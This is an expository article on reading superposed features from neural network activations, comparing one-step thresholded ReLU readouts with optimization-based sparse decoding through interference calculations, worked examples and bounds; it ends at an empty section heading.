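# Reading superposed features: one-step thresholded readout compared with optimization-based decoding

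## Features, superposition and the problem of reading them back

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of d numbers, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks treat this list as a vector x in d-dimensional space and describe its content in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input whose value the activations should encode, such as whether a text is in French or whether it mentions a dog. In much of the theory, that value can be any number in a range, such as −1 to 1, and a feature is called "active" on an input when its value is not zero. Most of the examples below use the simplest case, a binary feature, which is 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent.

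The simplest arrangement would reserve one neuron, meaning one coordinate of the vector, for each feature. Some neurons in vision networks come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents m features in d dimensions, with m larger than d. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that a network can gain from this arrangement when few features are active at once, despite some cross-talk between them. The next layer then has to separate the features before it can use them, using only one linear map, a bias and a simple nonlinearity. Mathematicians who study the same problem under the name of compressed sensing use a full optimization procedure.

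Polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. A two-neuron example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Two features start on the two coordinate axes, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers everything. Whether features overlap therefore depends on their directions, not on what individual neurons respond to.

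### Activations as a sum of directions

The standard model gives each feature i a direction a_i, which is a vector of d numbers, and adds up the directions of the active features. If z_i is the value of feature i, then

x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_m a_m, or x = Az for short.

The matrix A, with d rows and m columns, is the dictionary; its columns are the feature directions. Only the way features combine in x is linear. Whether a text is in French is a complicated function of its characters, but once the network has computed the answer, it adds it to x as a multiple of a fixed vector. Part of the evidence for this linear model comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". The linear model is still an idealization. Shi and colleagues allow for a residual that the sum leaves out, and they cite work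 on language models in which some quantities vary along a curve instead of in a single direction.

One estimates feature i from x by taking the inner product of x with a vector b_i, the probe for that feature. The obvious probe is the feature's own direction, a_i. Suppose d = 2, a_1 = (1, 0) and a_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and their inner product is 0.6.

| Active features | Activations x | Reading along a_1 | Reading along a_2 |
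|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| feature 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Each reading contains the feature's own value plus interference, which is 0.6 times the other feature's value. In general, the reading of feature i equals z_i⟨b_i, a_i⟩ plus the interference, which is the sum of z_j⟨b_i, a_j⟩ over all other features j.

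With two features in two dimensions, the contamination is avoidable. The probe b_1 = (1, −0.75) has inner product 1 with a_1 and 0 with a_2, and b_2 = (0, 1.25) does the same for feature 2, so both readings are exact in every row of the table. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) draw the same situation in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. A clean reading requires a feature's probe to be orthogonal to the directions of the other features, but the directions themselves may overlap. These probes have length 1.25, so they amplify any noise in x somewhat more than probes of length 1 would.

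Interference sometimes makes a reading more accurate. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of text. They found that the feature directions were arranged so that "December" contributes to the reading of "Christmas". This contribution is usually right because the two words tend to occur together. It misleads in a passage about Christmas in July, an example from Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. Most of the theory leaves out such correlations and treats interference as error.

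### More features than dimensions

The repair above fails once a third feature enters the plane. Let a_3 = (0, 1). A clean probe for feature 1 would have to be orthogonal to both a_2 and a_3. Because these two vectors are not parallel, they span the plane, so only the zero vector is orthogonal to both, and its readout is zero for every input.

The same obstacle appears whenever m exceeds d. If the m probes are the columns of a matrix B, the readings are BᵀAz. For the readings to equal z even on inputs with a single active feature, BᵀA must be the m by m identity matrix, which has rank m. But BᵀA has rank at most d because A maps into a d-dimensional space, so no linear readout can recover z exactly. Shi and colleagues show that if the features vary independently with equal variance, every linear readout has an expected squared error, summed over features, of at least (m − d) times that variance.

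If features can take arbitrary real values, nonlinear readouts can fail too. In the three-feature example, a_2 = 0.6 a_1 + 0.8 a_3, so the feature vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) produce identical activations, and no procedure can tell which of them occurred. Restricting the values to 0 and 1 rules out this collision but not all collisions. Shi and colleagues take three directions of equal length at 120 degrees to one another. These sum to zero, so an input with every feature active produces the same activations as an input with none. Even when all the sums differ, the 2^m possible patterns must be represented in d coordinates of limited precision, and the gaps between them soon become too small to use.

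Sparsity changes this. A feature vector is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. The assumption suits language, since any given text expresses only a small fraction of possible concepts. Elhage and colleagues remark that a language model may store information about people whose names make up far less than one in a million of the words it processes. (They measure sparsity by the probability that a feature is zero, whereas compressed sensing counts nonzero entries. With many independent features the two measures agree closely, because the number of features active on an input is usually close to its average.) Specifying an arbitrary pattern of 10,000 binary features takes 10,000 bits, but if exactly ten are active, about 111 bits are enough.

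Sparsity can make recovery possible because x determines a k-sparse z whenever every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent. Suppose that two different k-sparse vectors z and z′ gave the same activations. Then A(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so some set of at most 2k columns would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the condition. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* states this condition and calls it reasonable once d is at least 2k. The three directions in the plane satisfy it for k = 1 because any two of them are independent. Someone who knows that only one feature is active can therefore tell from x = (0.6, 0.8) that it is feature 2.

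The argument guarantees that the answer is unique but gives no practical way to find it. *Analysis of the equivalence relationship between l0-minimization and lp-minimization* recounts that finding the sparsest z that fits x is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The guarantee also assumes exact activations. If some columns are nearly dependent, a little noise can make two different answers hard to tell apart.

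### From sparse coding to the superposition hypothesis

The idea that a few active elements out of many can account for a signal predates its use in artificial networks. In sparse coding, for which Shi and colleagues cite 1996 work by Olshausen and Field, neuroscientists describe a sensory input as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary that has more entries than the input has dimensions. *Maximal Dependence Capturing as a Principle of Sensory Processing* explains, for a model of this kind, that the equations have infinitely many solutions and that a preference for sparsity determines which one is chosen.

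In their work on compressed sensing, *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, Candes and Tao proved that solving a linear program is enough to reconstruct a sparse signal to high accuracy from a small number of random linear measurements. Here, the measurements are the activations and the signal is the feature vector.

Word embeddings have the same structure. A word with several meanings has a single vector, and *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) showed that the meanings lie in "linear superposition" inside it. Simple sparse coding recovered vectors close to the separate senses, each matched to one of about 2,000 recurring topics. Elhage and colleagues, who credit earlier interpretability papers with the hypothesis, applied it to the inner layers of networks and demonstrated superposition in small trained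 models. They gave two mathematical reasons why it is plausible. One is compressed sensing. The other is that a d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. Interference between any two features can therefore be small even when the features far outnumber the dimensions.

### What a decoder is

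A decoder is a rule that takes the activations and returns an estimate of the feature values. The comparison here is between two kinds.

A one-step readout applies a linear map, adds a bias and then applies a threshold or a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. In the table above, a threshold of 0.8 on each reading classifies all four cases correctly, even though the readings are contaminated. A layer of a neural network has the same form, so this decoder matters for what a network can do with its own activations.

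Optimization-based decoding searches for a sparse feature vector that reproduces x. The best-known version, L1 decoding, picks the candidate with the smallest sum of absolute values. Iterative versions estimate some features, subtract what the estimate explains and repeat. In these methods, the estimate of one feature can depend on how much of x the others already explain, whereas a one-step readout applies each feature's probe separately.

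Elhage and colleagues describe compressed sensing algorithms as in principle much more powerful than the single layer in their models. They conclude that if the dimension is too small for any algorithm to recover the features, it is also too small for one layer. The converse does not hold, so a proof that L1 decoding succeeds on some dictionary does not show that the next layer of a network could use the same features.

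### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the claim that networks "store features linearly". Linear representation means that the activation vector x is a sum of directions a_1, …, a_m weighted by the feature values z_1, …, z_m, or x = Az. Linear accessibility means that each feature can be read from x with a fixed probe b_i, where ⟨b_i, x⟩ differs from z_i by less than a tolerance ε on every input in a specified set, usually all the k-sparse ones.

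Earlier work often did not distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Garg and colleagues quote Elhage and colleagues, who write that linear representations make features "linearly accessible" because a neuron in the next layer can select a feature that has its own direction. The neuron can compute an inner product with that direction, but the result includes interference from every other active feature, and the equation x = Az does not guarantee that this interference stays below ε.

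Shi and colleagues give an extreme example of this gap. Two independent binary features share a single dimension in opposite directions, so that x = z_1 − z_2. The features are linearly represented by construction, yet the best linear estimate of either one leaves half of its variance unexplained, however rare the features are. ReLU(x) returns z_1 and ReLU(−x) returns z_2 except when both features are active, in which case x = 0 and both appear absent. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the ReLU readout leaves only about 1% of the variance unexplained. A linear probe's poor score is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the feature.

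Features can also be linearly accessible when their directions are far from orthogonal. Garg and colleagues start from a set of nearly orthogonal vectors. They add a large multiple of one common vector to each to get the feature directions, and a large multiple of a different common vector to each to get the probes. All the feature directions then point almost the same way, and so do all the probes. But the two common vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the original vectors, so each probe still responds to its own feature and hardly at all to the others. Such arrangements are impossible if directions and probes must all have length close to 1 and the tolerance is small. Each probe must then nearly coincide with its feature's direction, and different features must have nearly orthogonal directions.

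### Storing, reading and computing

How much superposition a network can support depends on what it has to do with the features. If it only has to store them, d must be large enough for the activations to determine every k-sparse feature vector, with any decoder allowed. Optimization-based decoding is the benchmark here because a practical optimization procedure has been proven to recover the features.

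One-step reading requires d to be large enough for a fixed set of probes, each with its own bias and threshold, to read the features. This can never take fewer dimensions than storage, since a one-step readout is one of the decoders that storage permits. How many more it takes depends on the guarantee. A uniform guarantee covers every k-sparse input, even one in which all the interference falls on one feature with the same sign. A typical-case guarantee allows failure on a small share of randomly drawn inputs. Vompa uses a guarantee closely related to the typical-case one, which fixes the set of active features and draws the directions at random, and shows that it needs markedly fewer dimensions than the uniform guarantee when k is large. Two bounds on linear reading can therefore differ widely without contradicting each other if they are for different guarantees.

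Computing new features also raises the question of how many neurons are needed. Garg and colleagues note that a next layer with d_2 neurons has only d_2 linear probes, so it cannot have a separate neuron for each of the m features it receives if m is larger than d_2. Layers also do more than copy features; one might compute whether a text is in French and also mentions a dog, which is the logical AND of two features. A single neuron can compute one such AND, because ReLU(z_1 + z_2 − 1) equals 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. But 10,000 features form almost 50 million pairs. A layer that computes many of these ANDs has to share its neurons among them and store the results in overlapping directions. Interference in the inputs then carries into the computation, and the outputs also interfere with one another.

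## Reading a feature in one step

A one-step readout of all m features has the form ReLU(Wx + b). The rows of W are the probes b_1, …, b_m, and the vector b holds one bias per feature. Useful biases are usually negative, so we write the bias of feature i as −t. To estimate that feature, we project x onto its probe, subtract t, and set any negative result to zero, which gives ReLU(⟨b_i, x⟩ − t).

### Projection, bias and rectification

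Projection turns x into a single number. If the probe has inner product 1 with its own feature's direction, this number is z_i + q, where q is the interference from the other active features. The two remaining operations act only on this sum, so they treat signal and interference alike.

For an inactive feature the sum is just q, and the correct output is 0. Rectification removes negative interference of any size, even when t = 0. Subtracting t first also removes positive interference up to t. If q exceeds t, the output is q − t and the feature wrongly appears weakly active.

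For an active binary feature, the sum is 1 + q, and the output is 1 + q − t as long as that is positive. The output then includes all of the interference, whether positive or negative, and the bias subtracts t from the signal. If q is t − 1 or less, the output is zero and the feature is lost. Filtering therefore helps only with inactive features, but these are the great majority. If ten of 10,000 features are active, 9,990 outputs should be zero. Vompa also analyses interference on active and inactive features separately.

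Five directions in a plane show all of these effects. Let a_1 to a_5 be unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart, each serving as its own probe. Neighbouring directions have inner product 0.31, and the other pairs have inner product −0.81. A bias of −0.31 is just enough to make the readouts of the inactive features zero when one feature is active.

| Active features | Readings of features 1 to 5 | Outputs with bias −0.31 and ReLU |
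|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the only error is the shrinkage from 1 to 0.69. When features 1 and 2 are active, their positive interference cancels the shrinkage. When features 1 and 3 are active, the output is zero for both and positive for feature 2, which is inactive, because a_1 + a_3 equals 0.62 a_2. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, this is another collision that no decoder can resolve. If the features are binary, the length of x rules out feature 2 being active alone, but this readout does not use the length.

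Lengthening the probes and increasing t by the same factor can correct the shrinkage for only one feature value. Multiplying every output in the table by 1.45 brings 0.69 back to 1, but a feature with value 0.5 gives a reading of 0.5, which becomes 0.19 after the bias and 0.28 after the multiplication. Shi and colleagues describe choosing the bias as a trade-off between removing small positive interference and preserving active signals, which depends on how the features are distributed. How large t must be depends on the size of the interference.

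### Three meanings of "readable"

Whether a one-step readout succeeds depends on the standard it has to meet. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three standards for binary features.

A feature is linearly separable if some probe gives a higher reading on every input that has the feature than on any input that lacks it. The gap between the two groups of readings can be arbitrarily small.

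A feature is readable within ε if some probe and bias give a reading less than ε from the feature's true value, 0 or 1, on every input. This is the linear accessibility of Garg and colleagues, applied to binary features. The reading is not passed through a ReLU before it is compared with the true value.

To test whether the features are ReLU-readable, one applies the ReLU to all m readings and measures the distance between the result and the vector of true values. The features are ReLU-readable if the expected distance over inputs is below ε. Hänni and colleagues attribute this standard to earlier work on superposition, including that of Elhage and colleagues. It tolerates large errors on rare inputs, but it counts the errors of all features together.

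The pair of features that shares one dimension, x = z_1 − z_2, shows how the three standards differ. Suppose first that the two features are never active together. Then x is 1 when feature 1 is active and 0 or −1 when it is not, so feature 1 is separable. The linear reading with the smallest worst-case error, 1/4, is x/2 + 1/4, which gives 3/4 when the feature is active and 1/4 or −1/4 when it is not. ReLU(x) has no error, since it gives 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it is not.

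Now suppose that the features are independent and that each is active with probability p. When both are active, x is 0, just as it is when neither is, so feature 1 is no longer separable and no probe can read it within any ε below 1/2. But the expected length of the ReLU readout's error is only √2·p², or about 0.00014 when p is 1%, so features can be ReLU-readable without being separable.

Readability within some ε below 1/2 implies separability, because the readings of the two groups then lie on opposite sides of 1/2. But separability guarantees very little accuracy. If the readings in each group span a width s and a gap g lies between the groups, the largest error after the best rescaling and shift is s/(2(s + g)). In the two-feature example with a_1 = (1, 0) and a_2 = (0.6, 0.8), the readings along a_1 are 0 and 0.6 without feature 1, and 1 and 1.6 with it. Here s = 0.6 and g = 0.4, so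 the error with this probe is 0.3. As the gap shrinks towards zero, the error approaches 1/2, the same as answering 1/2 for every x.

The best filter may also depend on the standard. A ReLU lets through positive interference of any size unless a bias removes it, and the bias also shrinks the signal. If a network's features can be read to within ε, a better filter would set readings up to ε to zero and leave larger ones unchanged. Hänni and colleagues propose such filters for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find feature directions in another network's activations. They cite suggestive evidence that these filters work better there than a ReLU.

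### The decoder decides what counts as recoverable

These standards affect even how many features a layer is counted as holding. Shi and colleagues take their definition of superposition from Prieto and colleagues. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps at least one other and a single decoder, of any kind, can recover every feature. The decoder recovers a feature if it leaves at most a fraction ε of the feature's variance unexplained.

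Shi and colleagues apply this definition to the pair in one dimension. The ReLU readout leaves a fraction p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, so it recovers both features whenever p is at most ε/(1 + ε). With a 5% tolerance, each feature can be active on at most about 4.8% of inputs. A linear decoder misses half the variance and recovers neither feature. These activations therefore hold two recoverable features per dimension if the decoder may use a ReLU, but no features in superposition if it must be linear. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition, and use "linear superposition" for cases where a linear decoder is accurate enough.

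Whether sharing the dimension is the better choice depends on p. Shi and colleagues compare it with giving the whole dimension to feature 1 and always answering 0 for feature 2. That arrangement has an expected squared error of p, against 2p² for the shared dimension, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. They add that a better constant answer than 0 for feature 2 is its average, p, which lowers the error to p(1 − p). The shared dimension with its ReLU readout is then better only when p is below 1/3.

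### Combining features in the next layer

A layer usually reads features to combine them. Suppose two features are readable within ε, with readings r_1 and r_2. When both features are active, r_1 + r_2 − 1 is within 2ε of 1, and otherwise it is below 2ε. A single neuron that computes ReLU(r_1 + r_2 − 1) therefore gives the AND of the two features with an error below 2ε.

A second neuron can remove even this error if ε is below 1/4. Write y for r_1 + r_2 − 1 and take

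[ReLU(y − 2ε) − ReLU(y − 1 + 2ε)] / (1 − 4ε).

This expression is exactly 0 when y is at most 2ε and exactly 1 when y is at least 1 − 2ε, which covers every allowed input. Dividing by 1 − 4ε makes the transition steeper, but only by a factor of 1.67 when ε is 0.1. Hänni and colleagues prove more generally that if two features are readable within ε, two neurons are enough to make their AND and OR readable with some larger error, and a wider layer can bring the error back to ε.

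The same guarantee does not hold for features that are only separable. Hänni and colleagues consider activations (u, v) that can be any point of a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Feature 1 is present when u is above 0, and feature 2 is present when v is above 0. Each coordinate perfectly separates its own feature, and the two probes are at right angles. But the AND of the two features is 1 at the point (0.001, 1) and 0 at the point (0, 1). A readout within ε of the correct answer must change by more than 1 − 2ε between these points, and it must still change by that much if the first point is moved arbitrarily close to the second. A layer with finite weights can change its output by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between its inputs, so no such layer, however wide, can make the AND readable within a fixed ε below 1/2 on the whole square.

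Hänni and colleagues make the stronger claim that no further layer can make the AND even separable. Their square example does not quite show this, because the smaller of u and v is positive exactly when both features are present, and three neurons can compute it as ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) − ReLU(u − v). The claim becomes true if the example is changed slightly so that feature 2 also counts as present when v equals 0. The AND is then 0 at (0, 0.5) and 1 at (0.5, 0), so a separating readout must be higher at (0.5, 0). But moving (0, 0.5) slightly to the right changes the AND there to 1, and moving (0.5, 0) slightly down changes it to 0. The readout would therefore have to reverse the order of its two values however small the moves are, which is impossible because ReLU layers are continuous.

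That argument depends on inputs lying exactly on a boundary, which matters little in a network with limited numerical precision. The lack of a minimum gap matters more. With finitely many binary input patterns, a separable feature always has some gap, but it may be tiny. If the gap is 0.001, the next layer needs a slope of about 1,000 to turn it into a clear yes or no, which also amplifies any error along the same direction by the same factor.

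### The reconstruction experiments of 2022

The best-known demonstration of one-step readout comes from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. They generated feature vectors z in which each feature was 0 with probability S and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed z to d numbers, x = Az, and was trained to reconstruct z from them. Its output was AᵀAz + b in the linear version and ReLU(AᵀAz + b) in the ReLU version. Each feature's own direction thus served as its probe, and training adjusted only A and b.

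Training minimized the sum of the features' squared errors, each weighted by the feature's importance I_i. A feature with high importance represents one that would greatly help a real network with its task. In one experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, each feature's importance was 30% lower than the previous one's.

The linear version always kept the five most important features, gave each a direction at right angles to the others, and dropped the remaining 15. For a dropped feature, the bias supplied the average value. Sparsity made no difference to this solution. For independent, equally sparse features and the best choice of bias, the expected loss is proportional to

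Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖a_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_i ⟨a_i, a_j⟩².

The first sum is the loss from representing features weakly or not at all, and the second is the loss from interference. Sparsity changes only the variance of the features, which multiplies the whole expression.

With two features and one dimension, one can check directly that sharing does not pay. The directions are then just two numbers. Let α and β be their squares, and let feature 1 be at least as important as feature 2. The loss is

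I_1(1 − α)² + I_2(1 − β)² + (I_1 + I_2)αβ.

Replacing I_1 with the smaller I_2 can only lower this expression, and the result simplifies to I_2[1 + (1 − α − β)²]. The loss is therefore at least I_2, which is the loss from keeping feature 1 and dropping feature 2. If a linear network partly represents the second feature, interference adds at least as much loss as the partial representation removes. Elhage and colleagues note that linear models of this kind in effect perform principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

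The ReLU removes negative interference on inactive features, so two features stored in the directions 1 and −1 cause errors only when both are active. Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features and point out that inputs with at most one active feature dominate as sparsity increases, so these errors matter less.

On dense inputs, the ReLU version behaved like the linear one. As the inputs became sparser, it began to represent extra features, starting with the less important ones. At first it arranged them in antipodal pairs (two features with exactly opposite directions), and later in other shapes. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per feature stayed close to one half, the value for antipodal pairs, over a wide range of sparsity.

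Elhage and colleagues also mapped the transition for two features in one dimension. They varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second, trained ten models at each setting, and discarded the one with the highest loss. The second feature was either not represented, sharing the dimension with the first, or the only one represented, and the changes between these outcomes were abrupt. Shi and colleagues caution that such maps show the solutions that training reaches, which need not be the best ones. They also cite a calculation by Tom McGrath for the version without a bias, which found another outcome in which two important features at low sparsity can point the same way, so the network cannot tell them apart.

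When a network was trained on five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, the directions also formed the regular pentagon from the first table. The network learned a slightly negative bias, which cut off the positive interference between neighbours, and directions somewhat longer than 1, which compensated for the signal lost to the bias.

These arrangements depend on the features being independent. Prieto and colleagues trained similar networks on 12 features whose correlations followed a circle, like those between the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network placed the features around a circle, as a linear network did, so that correlated features reinforced one another's readings. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in antipodal pairs and used the ReLU to remove interference.

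Prieto and colleagues attribute part of this to the size of the weights. Filtering requires every direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about m, whereas projecting the features onto d dimensions without filtering requires a total of only d. A penalty on large weights therefore favours using the correlations. The two mechanisms can also work together, with correlated features supplying most of a reading while a negative bias and a ReLU remove the remaining interference.

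### Filtering without computing

In all of these reconstruction models, the ReLU comes after the probes, at the very end of the network. The correct output is the input itself, so the ReLU only has to clean up a reconstruction. It does not combine features into new ones. Hänni and colleagues accordingly describe the toy models as involving almost no computation. (Elhage and colleagues also trained a separate network to compute absolute values, which does put nonlinear neurons to work on the features.)

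The clean-up also uses one output neuron per feature. The model that compresses 400 features into 30 dimensions needs 400 ReLUs to read them out. If the next layer had only 30 neurons, it would have to work with sums of features that still contain interference.

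## How large interference is and what a bias removes

Choosing the bias of a one-step readout requires an estimate of how large interference usually is. If each feature's probe is its own direction, with length 1, the reading of feature i is

⟨a_i, x⟩ = z_i + Σ_{j≠i} z_j⟨a_i, a_j⟩.

Only active features contribute to the sum, so when k features are active, an inactive feature receives interference from k others and an active one from k − 1. The size of each contribution depends on the two features' overlap, which is the inner product of their directions.

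### Interference between random directions

If the directions are independent random unit vectors and the k active features all have the value 1, the interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). In coordinates where a_i lies along the first axis, its overlap with another direction a_j is the first coordinate of a_j. The distribution of this coordinate is symmetric around 0, so its average is 0. The squares of a_j's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so the overlap has variance 1/d. For a fixed a_i, the overlaps with different features are independent, so their variances add. The interference therefore has variance k/d for an inactive feature and (k − 1)/d for an active one.

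The estimate does not depend on m. A larger dictionary gives the readout more chances to make an error but does not make any single reading noisier. The noise stays small because overlaps with opposite signs mostly cancel. With 1,000 dimensions and 20 active features, a typical overlap is 0.032. Twenty overlaps of that size would add up to 0.63 if they all had the same sign, but their typical sum is 0.14.

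*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution of the readings in a nearly identical model, in which each coordinate of each direction is an independent normal variable with variance 1/d. The directions of inactive features don't contribute to x, so for a given x, the readings of these features are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖x‖/√d. This agrees with the estimate above, since ‖x‖ is usually close to √k. Errors cluster on inputs where x is unusually long, because every reading on such an input is noisier.

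For unit directions, the normal distribution is an approximation, which Vompa tested by simulation. Vompa ran 40,000 trials per setting, and each setting had 2 to 24 active features, up to 4,096 features in all and up to 512 dimensions. A trial failed if any reading missed its true value by more than a chosen tolerance. The predicted failure rate approached the observed one as failures became rarer, down to settings where one trial in 400 failed. With 4,096 features, that is an error probability below one in a million per feature. Vompa's proven bound for random directions is looser. In the case below, it allows a 0.19% probability per feature of interference above 0.5, about ten times the normal estimate.

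### A worked example

Let d = 1,000, k = 20 and m = 100,000. The noise has a standard deviation of √(20/1,000), or about 0.14. A threshold of 0.5, halfway between the two possible values of a binary feature, is about 3.5 standard deviations above zero. An inactive feature has a 0.02% chance of exceeding it, but with 99,980 inactive features, about 20 will. Roughly 40 features therefore exceed the threshold, and about half of them are false positives.

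The table gives the expected number of errors for several thresholds t. The last column gives the squared error of the outputs, summed over all features, when a ReLU with bias −t replaces the threshold.

| t | Inactive features above t | Active features below t | Squared error after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49,990 | 0.000 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 1,694 | 0.000 | 10.2 |
| 0.4 | 234 | 0.000 | 4.3 |
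| 0.5 | 20 | 0.003 | 5.4 |
| 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.8 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 reduces the expected number of errors from about 20 to about 0.3. An active feature is now more likely to fall below the threshold, but only 20 features can fail in this way. The total is lowest where a slight increase in t would add as many missed features as it removes false positives. If the noise is normal and equally large for both groups, this happens at

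t = 1/2 + (k/d) ln((m − k)/k),

which is 0.67 here. If errors on different features are nearly independent, a threshold of 0.65 gets all 100,000 features right on roughly 70% of inputs.

The errors depend much more strongly on k and d than on m. With the best threshold in each case, ten times as many features would raise the expected number of errors from 0.27 to 0.6. Twice as many active features would raise it to about 9, mostly missed features, while twice as many dimensions would lower it to about 0.0005. The clustering implied by Li and colleagues' result is also noticeable. At a threshold of 0.5, an input whose squared length is 9% (about two standard deviations) above average has about 35 false positives instead of 20.

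The last column shows how much a bias removes. Without a filter, the readings have a total squared error of about mk/d = 2,000, although the squares of the correct values sum to only 20. A ReLU alone removes the negative half of the interference. Adding a bias of −0.4 reduces the error to 4.3. This leaves 234 inactive features slightly positive, but their outputs are so small that a more negative bias would add more error by weakening the signal than it would remove. Detecting features requires a threshold near 0.67, whereas the ReLU output is most accurate with a bias near −0.4. Doubling the outputs at a bias of −0.5 restores the average output of an active feature to 1 and lowers the squared error to about 1.7, but only because every active feature has the same value.

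These figures all assume randomly selected active features. Deliberately activating the 20 features that overlap most with feature i could raise its interference to about 2.4, which is too high for any useful threshold to filter out. Guarantees that cover such inputs require many more dimensions.

### The least interference a linear readout can have

Random directions are close to the best possible arrangement, at least on average. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove the limit on how low average interference can go, using a short, standard argument about rank and trace. The limit applies to any choice of directions and probes, as long as each probe has an inner product of 1 with its own feature's direction (a gain of 1).

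Let M = BᵀA, where the probes are the columns of B. The entry M_ij is the reading of feature i when only feature j is active. The diagonal entries are the gains, so the trace of M is m. The rank of M is at most d, so M has at most d nonzero singular values s_1, …, s_d. The trace of a matrix is never larger than the sum of its singular values, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries of M. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

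m² ≤ (s_1 + … + s_d)² ≤ d(s_1² + … + s_d²) = d(m + Σ_{i≠j} M_ij²).

The off-diagonal squares therefore add up to at least m(m − d)/d. Dividing by the number of off-diagonal entries, m(m − 1), gives the limit

mean squared interference per pair of features ≥ (m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

The five directions of the pentagon meet this limit exactly. Half of their squared overlaps are 0.095 and half are 0.655, so the mean is 0.375, which equals the limit of (5 − 2)/(2 × 4). In the worked example, the limit is 0.00099 and the mean squared overlap of random directions is 0.001, so even a perfect arrangement would lower the average noise only from 0.1414 to about 0.1407.

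The gain must be fixed because shortening a readout's probes can make its interference arbitrarily small, but it shrinks the signal by the same factor. Borobia and colleagues illustrate this with three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another, for which the limit requires at least one interference term of size 1/2 or more. They scale the probes down to gains of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20, which reduces the largest interference term to 1/20, but rescaling each reading to a gain of 1 brings it back to 1/2.

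Shortening the probes can still reduce the squared error of a reconstruction. In the worked example, the best gain for a purely linear readout is about 0.01, which lowers the total squared error from 2,000 at a gain of 1 to 19.8. Answering 0 for every feature would give an error of 20, so the hundredfold improvement comes almost entirely from shrinking the outputs to nearly 0. Shi and colleagues derive the same ratio for any case where the features vary independently with equal variance and their directions cover the space evenly. Using each feature's own direction as its probe then gives m/d times the squared error of the best linear readout, whose probes are the same directions multiplied by d/m.

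### Estimating a value and detecting a feature

A linear readout cannot reconstruct more than d features exactly, and the limit shows how much interference must remain at unit gain. Detecting whether a binary feature is active doesn't require exact reconstruction, because the reading only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. A threshold can sometimes do this without error, as in the example of three directions at 120 degrees.

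| Active features | Readings of features 1 to 3 | Readings above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | none |
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 1 and 2 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | none |

By symmetry, the other single features and pairs behave the same way. A threshold of 0.25 therefore identifies the active features whenever there are at most two, even though interference changes the readings by 0.5 or more. It fails only when all the features are active, because that input produces the same readings as the empty input.

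In larger dictionaries, small overlaps are enough to guarantee detection. If no overlap exceeds μ in size, the interference on any reading is at most kμ, so a threshold of 1/2 makes no errors on any k-sparse input if kμ < 1/2. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because it allows for the worst case, in which all k overlaps have size μ and the same harmful sign.

Detection also needs a gap between the readings of active and inactive features. For features with varying strengths, Vompa requires the smallest active value, minus the largest error on any active feature, to exceed the largest reading of any inactive feature. With noise of 0.14, a feature of strength 0.1 would usually fail this test. If an active value can be arbitrarily close to zero, no threshold works on every input, because a barely active feature gives almost the same activations as an inactive one.

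A low mean squared interference does not guarantee detection either. Borobia and colleagues construct a dictionary by repeating d perpendicular directions several times. It meets the limit exactly, because each feature has zero overlap with most others and an overlap of 1 with its copies, but no decoder can tell a feature from its copies.

### Measurements on released dictionaries

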